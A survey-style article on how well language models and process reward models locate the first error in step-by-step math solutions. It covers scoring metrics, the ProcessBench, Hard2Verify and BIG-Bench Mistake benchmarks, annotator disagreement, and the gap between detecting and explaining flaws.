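# How well language models find the first error in someone else's reasoning

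## The task of finding the first error, and how it is scored

Language models often make mistakes when they write out solutions to mathematical problems. A checker receives a problem and a worked solution written by someone else, usually without an answer key. It must decide whether the solution is correct and, if not, which step contains the first error. Most research on this task uses mathematics, but the task also arises with physics solutions, program code and AI agents' logs.

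A reasoning chain, or chain, is a solution or proof written as a sequence of numbered steps. The solver is the person or model that wrote it, and the verifier is the person, model or program that judges it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) treats both roles as functions. The solver takes a problem and returns a solution. The verifier takes a problem and a solution and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

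Language models can act as verifiers in two ways. A critic writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict, and almost any general-purpose chat model will do this if the prompt asks for it. Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score every step without giving reasons. To turn these scores into a verdict, the user picks a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the first error.

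Developers can use such verdicts to train models. Much reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards the model when its final answer matches a known one, which a simple program can check, but a proof has no final answer to match. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that training models to write proofs needs automatic verifiers that check each step, because human experts cannot audit every attempt in a training run.

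Reviewers of proofs are short of time as well. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another evaluation, of proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, in which thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions by hand, with two or three referees on each. Authors can miss flaws in proofs they have already announced. InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI first counted six solutions to a set of ten problems, then cut the count to five when its solution to Problem 2 turned out to be logically flawed. Another, longer-term motive is what Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, call scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too difficult for most people to check unaided.

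### Whole chain, every step, or first error

People ask verifiers for three different outputs, and a verifier's score on one is weak evidence of how well it does on the others. Pandit and colleagues test all three on the same 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Three leading models of 2025 wrote the solutions, and human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps.

The least demanding task is to accept or reject the whole chain, which Pandit and colleagues count as sound only if every step is correct. In error location, the verifier gives the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if it finds no error. The most detailed task is to label every step, and their prompt for it asks for a list of yes or no answers, one per step. A full set of step labels determines the location of the first error, and that location determines the verdict on the whole chain, but the verdict doesn't determine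 the location, nor the location the full set of labels. A verifier may reject a chain because it found the real mistake or because it misjudged a correct step.

ProcessBench made locating the first error the standard form of the task. Its 3,400 chains come from twelve open models, and human experts marked the earliest error in each. Zheng and colleagues give a practical reason for stopping at the first error. Suppose step *k* computes x = 2 when the right value is x = 3. Later steps may obey every rule of algebra and still carry the wrong number, so whether to call them correct is a matter of judgment. Marking only the first error avoids most of that ambiguity, since every step before it is sound. It also suits a verifier that has to explain its verdicts. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a system that halts at the first claim to fail, on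 the grounds that reading further can obscure where the error began.

The verifier normally sees the whole chain, including an ending that may reveal there was an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, also tests a stricter setup, in which the verifier reads one step at a time with the later steps hidden and decides whether the current step introduces the first genuine error. Some faults belong to the solution as a whole rather than to any one step, such as a proof that establishes something other than what the question asked. The error report in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has a separate category for these. A test that accepts only a step number must assign such a fault to a step or leave it out, which is one of several reasons experts dispute the labels.

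### One chain, step by step

In one ProcessBench item, the problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the solution. Its steps are numbered from 0.

Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, which is true. Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 and correctly reaches cos 208°. But 208 lies outside the permitted range, so the solver needs another angle with the same cosine. Step 2 claims that cosine is symmetric about 180° and writes this down as

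$$\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta),$$

from which it gets cos 208° = cos(−28°). Step 3 notes that cosine is an even function, so that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and the chain heads for 28.

The correct answer is 152. Cos 568° is about −0.883 and cos 28° is about +0.883, so the chain dropped a minus sign. The item is a good one because step 2 correctly says that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180° but uses the wrong formula for that symmetry. The right formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208 into 152. A verifier that checks only the wording will miss the error, which it would find by putting a number into the formula.

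The human label for the first error is step 2. A verifier judging the whole chain should reject it. A verifier labelling every step should mark steps 0 and 1 correct and step 2 incorrect. Step 3 makes a true claim about even functions, but its conclusion, cos 208° = cos 28°, relies on the false formula. Pandit and colleagues tell their annotators to mark every step that relies on an earlier error as incorrect, though a more lenient annotator might mark step 3 correct. The first error is at step 2 under either convention.

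Zheng and colleagues print a critique of this chain by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open model that Alibaba built for long reasoning. The critique accepts steps 0 and 1, then goes back and forth over step 2 at length, discussing the evenness of cosine and the signs of the quadrants. Finally it tests θ = 30° and finds that the formula fails, since cos 150° is −√3/2 and cos 30° is +√3/2, so it names step 2. It had earlier mentioned the identity with 360° but did not connect it to the symmetry the solver had described in words. A location test still gives the critique full marks because it scores only the step number.

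### Acceptance rate, catch rate and the scores built on them

Two rates carry nearly all the information. The acceptance rate, which papers call the true positive rate or TPR, covers the sound chains:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{sound chains accepted}}{\text{all sound chains}}$$

The catch rate, or true negative rate (TNR), covers the flawed ones. Its definition depends on the task. In detection, any rejection of a flawed chain counts:

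$$\text{TNR}_{\text{detection}} = \frac{\text{flawed chains rejected}}{\text{all flawed chains}}$$

In location, the verifier must also name the right step:

$$\text{TNR}_{\text{location}} = \frac{\text{flawed chains whose first error the verifier names exactly}}{\text{all flawed chains}}$$

Papers use the same three letters for both, so a reader comparing two catch rates has to find out which one each paper means.

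Two common summaries combine the rates. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

ProcessBench calls the harmonic mean F1. The name can confuse readers because F1 usually combines recall on one class with precision, which behaves quite differently from the quantities averaged here. Pandit and colleagues added the word "balanced" to prevent this confusion.

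The table shows results for two hypothetical verifiers on an invented test of 100 sound and 100 flawed chains. The lazy verifier accepts all 200. The careful one accepts 90 of the sound chains and rejects 80 of the flawed ones, and it correctly locates the first error in 60 of those 80. The table also gives real results from Hard2Verify for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025.

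| Verifier | Task | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (invented) | either | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Careful (invented) | detection | 90 | 80 | 85 | 84.7 |
| Careful (invented) | location | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | location | 97.62 | 1.27 | 49.44 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5 | detection | 85.71 | 93.67 | 89.69 | 89.52 |
| GPT-5 | location | 78.57 | 62.66 | 70.61 | 69.72 |

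The harmonic mean caught on because a verifier that accepts every chain as sound scores 50 points on balanced accuracy but zero on balanced F1. Llama-3.3-70B comes close to being such a verifier. Its published rates fit a test set of 42 sound and 158 flawed chains, and if that is the split, it located the error in two of the 158.

GPT-5 is also much better at detecting that a chain is flawed than at locating the first error. Its catch rate falls from 93.67% for detection to 62.66% for location. Part of that fall comes from the wording of the request, because the detection figure is derived from step-by-step labels and the location figure from a prompt that asked directly for the first bad step. When Pandit and colleagues took the first error from the step labels instead, GPT-5's balanced accuracy for location rose to 76.72%, which implies a catch rate of about 68%. So even when both figures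 come from the same output, GPT-5 rejected roughly a quarter of the flawed chains in the test for the wrong step.

Pandit and colleagues put the score for pure guessing at 50 for both the detection and location scores, assuming that a guesser gets half of each class right. That is reasonable for detection but far too high for location. Their chains average a little over nine steps, so a guesser who rejects half of them and picks a step at random would name the right one in about 5% of flawed chains, for a balanced F1 near 10. A location score of 40 is therefore poor but well above chance.

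*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a verifier can lose marks: accepting a flawed chain (under-critical), rejecting a sound chain (over-critical), or rejecting a flawed chain but pointing to the wrong step. The paper's examples come from Qwen3-8B, another small Alibaba model. It accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and its commentary repeated the bad arithmetic instead of redoing it. It also rejected a sound step about a 4-by-5-yard rectangle, objecting to how the dimensions matched the diagram.

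A balanced F1 score alone doesn't show whether a model rejects too many sound chains or misses too many errors, so it is worth asking for both rates when only the F1 is quoted. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, two small models from 2024 both scored badly, for opposite reasons. Llama-3-8B was too strict, accepting only 7.8% of the sound chains, and had an F1 of 13.1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was too lenient. It accepted every sound chain but located the error in just 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8. In the harder tests that Pandit and colleagues ran a year later, the weak models mostly failed by being too lenient, with acceptance rates approaching 100% and catch rates approaching zero.

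### Why the same verifier can be trustworthy in one place and useless in another

Acceptance and catch rates do not depend on how many of the chains in the test are sound, because each is a fraction within a single class, sound or flawed. Plain accuracy varies with the mix of sound and flawed chains. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four parts of ProcessBench, 759 of the 1,000 chains are flawed, so a verifier that rejected every chain would get the verdict right 75.9% of the time.

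Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how plain accuracy and F1 can mislead someone choosing a verifier. They compare two automatic judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations (its true positive rate, or TPR) and clears 85% of the harmless responses (its true negative rate, or TNR). Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B scores higher on plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, and on F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They argue that the judge's job is to measure how often different models misbehave, and that the difference it can detect between two models is proportional to TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is Youden's J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

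That is a good reason for picking a verifier by balanced accuracy when the aim is to compare models. Somebody holding a proof that a verifier has just accepted wants to know something else, namely how likely the proof is to be sound. This is the precision of the verifier's acceptances, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sound chains among those that went in. If that share is π, then

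$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

with the rates written as fractions. Give the careful verifier 1,000 chains of which half are sound. It accepts 450 of the 500 sound ones and wrongly lets through 100 of the 500 flawed ones, so 450 of its 550 acceptances, or 82%, are sound. Now give it 1,000 chains of which only a tenth are sound. It accepts 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, and 33% of what it accepts is sound. The verifier has not changed. The harder the problems, the fewer sound chains the solver produces and the less an acceptance is worth.

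Lu and colleagues point out that a verifier's precision is also the accuracy a solver reaches if it keeps writing new solutions until the verifier accepts one. They define verifier gain as this accuracy minus the solver's accuracy on its own.

In a Google DeepMind research project, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) encountered the low-base-rate case on real mathematics. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, they ran an AI agent on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. The agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could mark 200 of those definitely right or wrong, and found 63 (31.5%) technically correct and the other 137 fundamentally flawed.

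These results don't show that the verifier was bad. Nobody knows what share of sound answers it accepted, since the team could not have graded output on all 700 problems. But suppose there was one answer per problem and the verifier accepted 90% of the sound ones. Since it accepted 63 sound answers, about 70 of the 700, or 10%, would have been sound. It also accepted 137 of the other 630, so it would have caught 78% of the flawed answers. These rates are nearly the same as those of the careful verifier at the base rate where two thirds of its acceptances are wrong.

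## Which step counts as the first error

The human annotators who mark the first error in a chain often disagree about which step it is, even when they agree that the chain is flawed. Consider an invented problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and 2 boxes of 10 pencils. A pen costs 2 euros and a pencil costs 1 euro. What does the whole stock cost? A solver writes:

1. There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens.
2. There are 2 × 10 = 30 pencils.
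3. The pens cost 36 × 2 = 72 euros.
4. The pencils cost 30 × 1 = 30 euros.
5. The total is 72 + 30 = 112 euros.
6. Step 2 was wrong. 2 × 10 = 20, so the pencils cost 20 euros and the total is 92 euros.

The right answer is 92, and almost anyone would call step 2 the first error. Whether steps 3 to 6 count as correct, and whether the whole chain counts as sound, depends on conventions, which differ between test sets.

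### Sources of disagreement

Which step contains the first error depends on how the text is divided. If the solver had counted the pens and the pencils in one paragraph, the first error would be in step 1, and a verifier that wrongly objected to the number of pens would still be scored as correct. Zheng and colleagues found that some models spread one inference over several paragraphs while others packed several inferences into one. For ProcessBench, they removed every line break and had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct put in new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they dropped any whose final answer changed.

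Dividing a solution into new steps can also remove the error. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each step of a proof into smaller inferences before checking them. Two experts examined 50 of these splits and concluded that the first error was still present in 43. Checking only final answers would miss most of these losses.

Step 4 of the pencil chain does correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Examiners who give credit for such work call it "error carried forward", but Pandit and colleagues give no credit and count the step as incorrect. This rule matters most when a verifier has to label every step. Hard2Verify has 780 incorrect steps in roughly 158 flawed chains, about five per chain, so a verifier that finds the first error and rejects most of what follows can get several labels right by finding one error.

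A true claim without support is harder to label. If a proof says that n² + n is "clearly" even, most readers will let it pass, since one of n and n + 1 is even. But nobody should accept an unsupported claim that is as hard as the original problem. The difficult cases lie in between. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects "the solution's validity", which the annotator judges. Pandit and colleagues give a more specific rule for phrases such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument". Annotators must check that the earlier argument carries over, and they accept the step if it does. Wang and colleagues mark the earliest "material proof break", and when their annotators disagree, they discuss whether the disputed step is recoverable. A proof with a small, repairable gap could therefore be labeled sound in Wang and colleagues' data and flawed in Hard2Verify,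 whose annotators are told to record every error "no matter how minor".

When a proof omits a case, there is no text to mark as the error. Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to mark the last step of the proof if the top-level argument misses a case, and to mark the step that states an intermediate result if the gap is in deriving that result. In their toy example, a proof about all real numbers splits into positives and negatives, then proves the positive case only for integers. Annotators should mark the conclusion of the positive case. The proof also leaves out zero, which the guidelines do not mention, and under the same rule that omission would make the last step incorrect too. Another annotator could reasonably mark the step that made the split. Wang and colleagues' system checks at that step whether the cases are exhaustive.

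Some steps contain no false statement but do not help the solver. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) scores each step separately on whether its mathematics is valid on its own, whether it agrees with the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it moves efficiently towards the solution. If the solver of the pencil problem had added up the price of the 36 pens one at a time, that work would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Efficiency scores are useful for training a solver, but efficiency has no bearing on whether a step is sound. The paper's labelling prompt also uses "circular logic" for a step that repeats an established conclusion. A proof that repeats itself can still be sound, but an argument that is circular in the usual sense proves nothing because it assumes its conclusion.

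In step 6, the solver finds its own mistake. Models that reason at length before answering often do this. Under the ProcessBench convention, the chain is still flawed at step 2, even though it reaches the right answer by a valid route. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer of 92 would call the chain sound.

### BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Three test sets account for much of the evidence on error location, and they settle these questions in different ways.

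*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 reasoning chains written by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn. Its five tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, deducing an order from clues, doing multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). The team chose tasks where mistakes would be unambiguous and annotators would need no expertise. The model wrote one line at a time and each line counted as a step, so nobody had to split the text afterwards.

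One chain sorts the words *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*. Its fourth step gives the order as *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa* and leaves out *hypochlorite*. Step 4 is labelled as the first error, even though the fifth step puts the word back without comment and the final answer is right. In four of the tasks, at least three annotators read each chain, stopping at the first step they thought incorrect, and the majority decided the label. For Dyck languages, the team mostly used a program that compared each step with the expected one.

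The annotators agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.979 on word sorting to 0.998 on tracking objects. But in multi-step arithmetic, where alpha was 0.984, 255 of the 300 chains end in a wrong answer and only 238 have a marked mistake. At least 17 chains reached a wrong answer through steps that the majority of annotators accepted. Some of these answers may be correct but in an unexpected format, since the team required an exact match, and the annotators probably missed errors in the others.

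ProcessBench moved the task to mathematics that experts find hard. It draws 400 problems from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain competition and olympiad problems. In each part, half the chains reach a correct final answer and half reach a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and required them to pass an exam. The annotators still hesitated over chains when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions.

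Three experts labelled each chain independently. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. It discarded the chain if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The team also discarded the chains, under 1%, that the experts had marked correct despite a wrong final answer. This filter would have caught the 17 arithmetic chains in BIG-Bench Mistake.

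For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. The models marked the start and end of each step themselves, and the team dropped solutions with a few long, dense steps. Of the 200 remaining solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, which a verifier can't check by comparing final answers. The labels come from an initial annotation followed by three rounds of review. The 52 annotators could consult official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models. Pandit and colleagues describe the language models' role as "strictly" assistive, but a label reached with a model's help is less independent of the verifiers being tested. They publish no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how often the reviewers overturned a first judgment.

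| | BIG-Bench Mistake | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
| Size | 2,186 chains | 3,400 chains | 200 chains, 1,860 steps |
| Solvers | PaLM 2 Unicorn | Twelve open models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Who cut the steps | The solver, line by line | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, afterwards | The solver, with markers |
| Labels | At least three non-experts, or a program | Three to five experts | One annotation, three reviews |
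| Steps after the first error | No label | No label | Incorrect if they depend on an error |
| Disputed chains | Majority label | Discarded | Settled in review |

### Agreement falls as the problems get harder

Zheng and colleagues report in a table how many annotators it took to get three matching labels, including how often the first three agreed and how often a flawed chain needed all five.

| Part of ProcessBench | Flawed: first three agree | Flawed: five needed | Sound: first three agree |
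|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Even on grade-school word problems, three experts who could see the answer picked the same step in only two thirds of the flawed chains. Agreement is lower on flawed chains than on sound ones partly because experts who find an error can choose among seven or eight steps, while those who find none all give the same label. Two experts who both reject a chain count as disagreeing if they pick different steps, and the published figures don't separate these cases from disagreements about whether there is an error at all.

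These percentages cover only the chains that Zheng and colleagues kept. Averaged over the whole test, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the kept chains. If the discarded chains made up 30% of the total, they agreed on about 46% of all the chains they read.

The same figures give a rough human ceiling. An expert picked at random from those who read an Omni-MATH chain would match its final label about 83% of the time for flawed chains and about 94% for sound ones, a balanced F1 of roughly 88. Even this estimate is too high, because each expert's own vote helped decide the label. A verifier that scores above 88 on Omni-MATH agrees with the final label more often than the experts who produced it, and small differences between two such verifiers may only reflect which one shares the annotators' habits.

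### What discarding disputed chains does to a test

If five experts can't agree on the first error in a chain, there is a good case for discarding the chain. Any single label will be partly arbitrary, and a test that includes it will mark some good verifiers wrong at random. Removing such chains makes the comparison between models less noisy.

Discarding these chains makes the test easier than the work people use verifiers for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier names the right step on 80% of the kept chains and would match a careful adjudicator on 40% of the discarded ones. If 30% of chains were discarded, its score on the full set would be 68%, but the published score would be 80%. The true figure for the discarded chains is unknown because they have no labels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may include particularly challenging problems and so bias the test.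 Flawed chains cause more disputes than sound ones, so the filter probably removed a larger share of them. Someone checking a new proof has no such filter, and a second opinion is often most useful on the proofs that experts disagree about.

Zheng and colleagues also warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad-level problems. There seems to be no published audit in which outsiders relabel a sample of ProcessBench. A small audit would be enough. A new panel could label 100 flawed Omni-MATH chains without seeing the existing labels, and the results would show how much of a verifier's remaining error rate comes from its own mistakes rather than wrong labels.

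### Labels that record more than one step number

A single index hides whether step 5 of the pencil chain is wrong in its own right or only because of step 2. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, deal with this by recording which earlier steps each step uses. They define the premises of step $s_i$ as a set $P_i$ of earlier steps with two properties. The set must be enough to verify the step, and it must be minimal, so that removing any member makes verification impossible. With $F = 1$ for "verifiable" and $F = 0$ for "not verifiable",

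$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1, \qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i.$$

A reasoning chain can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. A step has a native error if it contains a miscalculation or does not follow from its premises. It has an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but at least one premise is incorrect. The method asks a model to identify each step's premises, checks each step using only those premises, and then follows the arrows to find accumulation errors.

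In the pencil chain, step 4 has an accumulation error, because its only incorrect input is the 30 from step 2. Step 5 has a native error, because 72 + 30 is 102, not 112. Step 3 comes after the first error but is correct, because it uses only step 1. A solver who corrected only step 2 would still get the wrong total, and only the graph shows this.

Models are fairly good at finding premises on easy material. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recovered 94% of the true premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, but only 69% of the premises it proposed on MATH were correct. Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking steps against their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. They tested reasoning chains from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on problems no harder than MATH, which are easier than olympiad proofs. The definition is also somewhat ambiguous, because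 a step may follow from either of two minimal sets of premises, one sound and the other not.

Premise links alone do not settle how to treat step 6. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) adds two rules for chains that correct themselves. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting afresh is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. The table applies each convention to the pencil chain.

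| Step | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Mukherjee and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 36 pens | Sound | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 30 pencils | First error | Incorrect | Native error | Incorrect |
| 3. Pens cost 72 | No label | Correct | Correct | Unclear |
| 4. Pencils cost 30 | No label | Incorrect | Accumulation error | Incorrect |
| 5. Total 112 | No label | Incorrect | Native error | Incorrect |
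| 6. Total 92 | No label | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Most readers would call step 3 correct, but Yang and colleagues' two rules don't cover it because it doesn't build on the mistake, correct it, or take a new approach.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing PRMs cope with self-correction. They compared chains that were correct throughout with chains that contained an error, corrected it and reached the right answer. The best of three PRMs judged 98% of the error-free chains correct but only 88% of the self-correcting ones. For the worst, the rate fell from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues treat these drops as failures, which they are for someone choosing between final answers. But a PRM that rejects a self-correcting chain because of the wrong step follows the ProcessBench convention, so part of the drop comes from a change in the definition of a correct chain.

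Other work on self-correcting chains disagrees on whether a mistake still counts as an error if the solver later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the chain ends correctly. Its labelling prompt shows the annotating model the rest of the chain, so the model can use the solver's later correction as evidence that the step was wrong. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens. DeltaBench divides each chain into sections and tags each section for changes of strategy, usefulness, errors and the correctness of any reflection, so it distinguishes a wasteful detour from a false statement.

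According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), DeltaBench leaves out errors that the chain later corrects, and its section-level labels are too coarse to locate the faulty sentence. The paper's own test labels individual sentences and includes corrected errors. At that level of detail, only 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences contained anything an annotator could verify.

### A labelling rule for practical use

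Someone who wants to test a verifier on their own material could adopt the following rule, which borrows from several of these schemes.

1. Cut the text before anyone judges it, with one claim and its justification per step. Have annotators copy out the offending words as well as the step number, so that the label survives a different cut.
2. Mark the earliest step that is false, or that does not follow from the problem, the earlier sound steps and correctly applied known results, provided that the final conclusion relies on it.
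3. Count a true but unsupported claim as an error if the intended reader could not fill the gap in a line or two, and tag it as a justification gap.
4. If the solver omits a case, mark the first step that states its conclusion as though every case were covered.
5. Ignore repetition and slow methods.
6. If the solver withdraws a mistake and nothing later depends on it, note both step numbers and keep reading.
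7. Keep disputed chains, with every annotator's vote, and report the verifier's score on them separately.

Under this rule, the pencil chain is sound, with a note that step 6 withdraws step 2. Without step 6, step 2 would be the first error.

The second and sixth points take a lot of effort to apply, because an annotator has to work out what the conclusion depends on before deciding whether a false step matters. A model could draft the premise links, but if it misses one in ten, as GPT-4o did on MATH, a person will still have to check them. The third point brings back some of the subjectivity the rule is meant to remove, since annotators will differ about what the intended reader can fill in. Writing a few worked examples at the start will help more than refining the wording.

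The scores will also no longer be comparable with published ones. For example, a verifier that names step 2 in the full pencil chain is correct under the ProcessBench convention but wrong under this one. If the annotations also record the withdrawn errors, both scores can be computed from them.

Expert time is the largest expense. Experts on Hard2Verify spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution and another 63 reviewing it, or about 16 minutes a step. Keeping chains that experts disagree on saves some of this time. If five experts read every chain that ProcessBench discarded, the test used about 5.6 expert readings for each chain it kept, and nearly two fifths of all the readings went to discarded chains. Keeping those chains would have lowered the number of readings per chain to about four.

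## Solving a problem versus criticising someone else's solution

The literature makes three different claims about how solving a problem relates to criticising someone else's solution, often within a few lines of one another, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that a model can solve a problem and still miss the error in another solver's solution to it. To test that, the same model has to do both tasks on the same problem. The second is that a model can fail to find an error and yet repair it once someone points to the step. The useful comparison here is between the model's repairs when it is given the true location and when it is given a wrong one. The third is that checking a solution is easier than producing one. This is the hardest to test, because a yes-or-no verdict is often right by luck and a proof almost never is.

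One model might write sound solutions to 30% of a set of problems, correctly judge 90% of other people's solutions, and still miss errors in solutions to problems it can solve itself.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) splits an evaluator's work into tasks that a single model can learn together. The table applies the main tasks to the pencil problem, for a solver who answers 112 euros.

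| Task | The model sees | The model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer | "92 euros" |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Whether the answer has a flaw | "Yes" |
| Critique | Question, answer | What the flaw is | "There are 20 pencils, not 30" |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Whether the critique is valid | "Yes" |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A better answer | "92 euros" |

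The OpenAI team trained each model on all of these tasks jointly, so that the model writing critiques had the same knowledge as the model writing answers. Most of the work used summaries of short texts, but it also included four synthetic tasks that a program could mark. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a valid critique identifies a wrong digit and gives its correct value. For example, if the model answers 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629, the critique should state that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

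The generator-discriminator gap is how much better a model judges answers than it writes them. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better it detects flawed answers than it explains what is wrong with them. The generator-critique gap compares writing answers with explaining flaws. The discriminator-critique gap matters most to people who rely on a critic, because someone who cannot judge an answer unaided needs to know why it is wrong, as well as whether it is.

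Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and people given critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to critique answers catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones as the models grew. They concluded that even large models had relevant knowledge they did not put into words. That conclusion assumes that a right verdict reflects knowledge of the flaw. A model can also reject an answer because the answer is clumsy or looks unlike most correct answers, and then it has no hidden knowledge of the flaw to express.

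*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example of the same gap four years later. The problem is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The right count is 48, and the solver reported 54. A verifier without special training correctly rejected the solution, so a test that scored only verdicts would mark the verifier right. But it then explained that the count should be 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54, "which matches the student's result". It also approved the solver's logic for the case in which all three sums are odd, which never occurs because the sums add up to 2(a + b + c), an even number.

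Locating an error falls between discrimination and critique, because the verifier must name a step but need not give a valid reason. GPT-5, a far stronger model, shows the same kind of gap on Hard2Verify, where its catch rate is lower for locating errors than for detecting them.

### A finished answer can be easier to check than one step

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that checking a finished answer can be easy even when checking a single step towards it is intractable. Their proof uses Boolean circuits, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. The solver has to find inputs that make the output true, and a verifier can check a finished answer by running the circuit on those inputs.

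Now let the solver choose the inputs one at a time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a partial choice valid if at least one way of completing it makes the output true, and a step is sound if it leaves the choice valid. Take any circuit ψ with inputs u, add one more input x₀, and define

$$C(x_0, u) = x_0 \lor \psi(u).$$

C has a solution, because setting x₀ to true satisfies it whatever u is. If the solver's first step sets x₀ to false instead, C is then true only if ψ(u) is true, so the step is sound if and only if some u satisfies ψ. Because ψ could be any circuit, judging this step is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

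An unreliable verifier doesn't avoid this difficulty. If a fast verifier never objected to a sound step and objected to an unsound step only 1% of the time, it would have about a two-thirds chance of objecting at least once in 110 runs on the same unsound step. That would amount to a fast randomised test for unsatisfiable circuits, which theorists also consider very unlikely to exist.

The construction also shows that detecting an error can be easier than locating it. Suppose the solver sets x₀ to false, fills in the rest, and ends with an output of false. A single evaluation shows that the answer is wrong. But the solver went wrong at the first step if ψ has no solution and at a later step if it has one, so locating the error requires determining whether ψ has a solution.

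"Sound" here means that success is still possible, though, whereas the labelling rules for ProcessBench and Hard2Verify require a correct step to be true and to follow from what came before. Setting x₀ to false makes no claim, so it can't be true or false. The proof applies directly to a verifier that must judge whether the solver is still on course, which is how Pandit and colleagues describe PRM scores.

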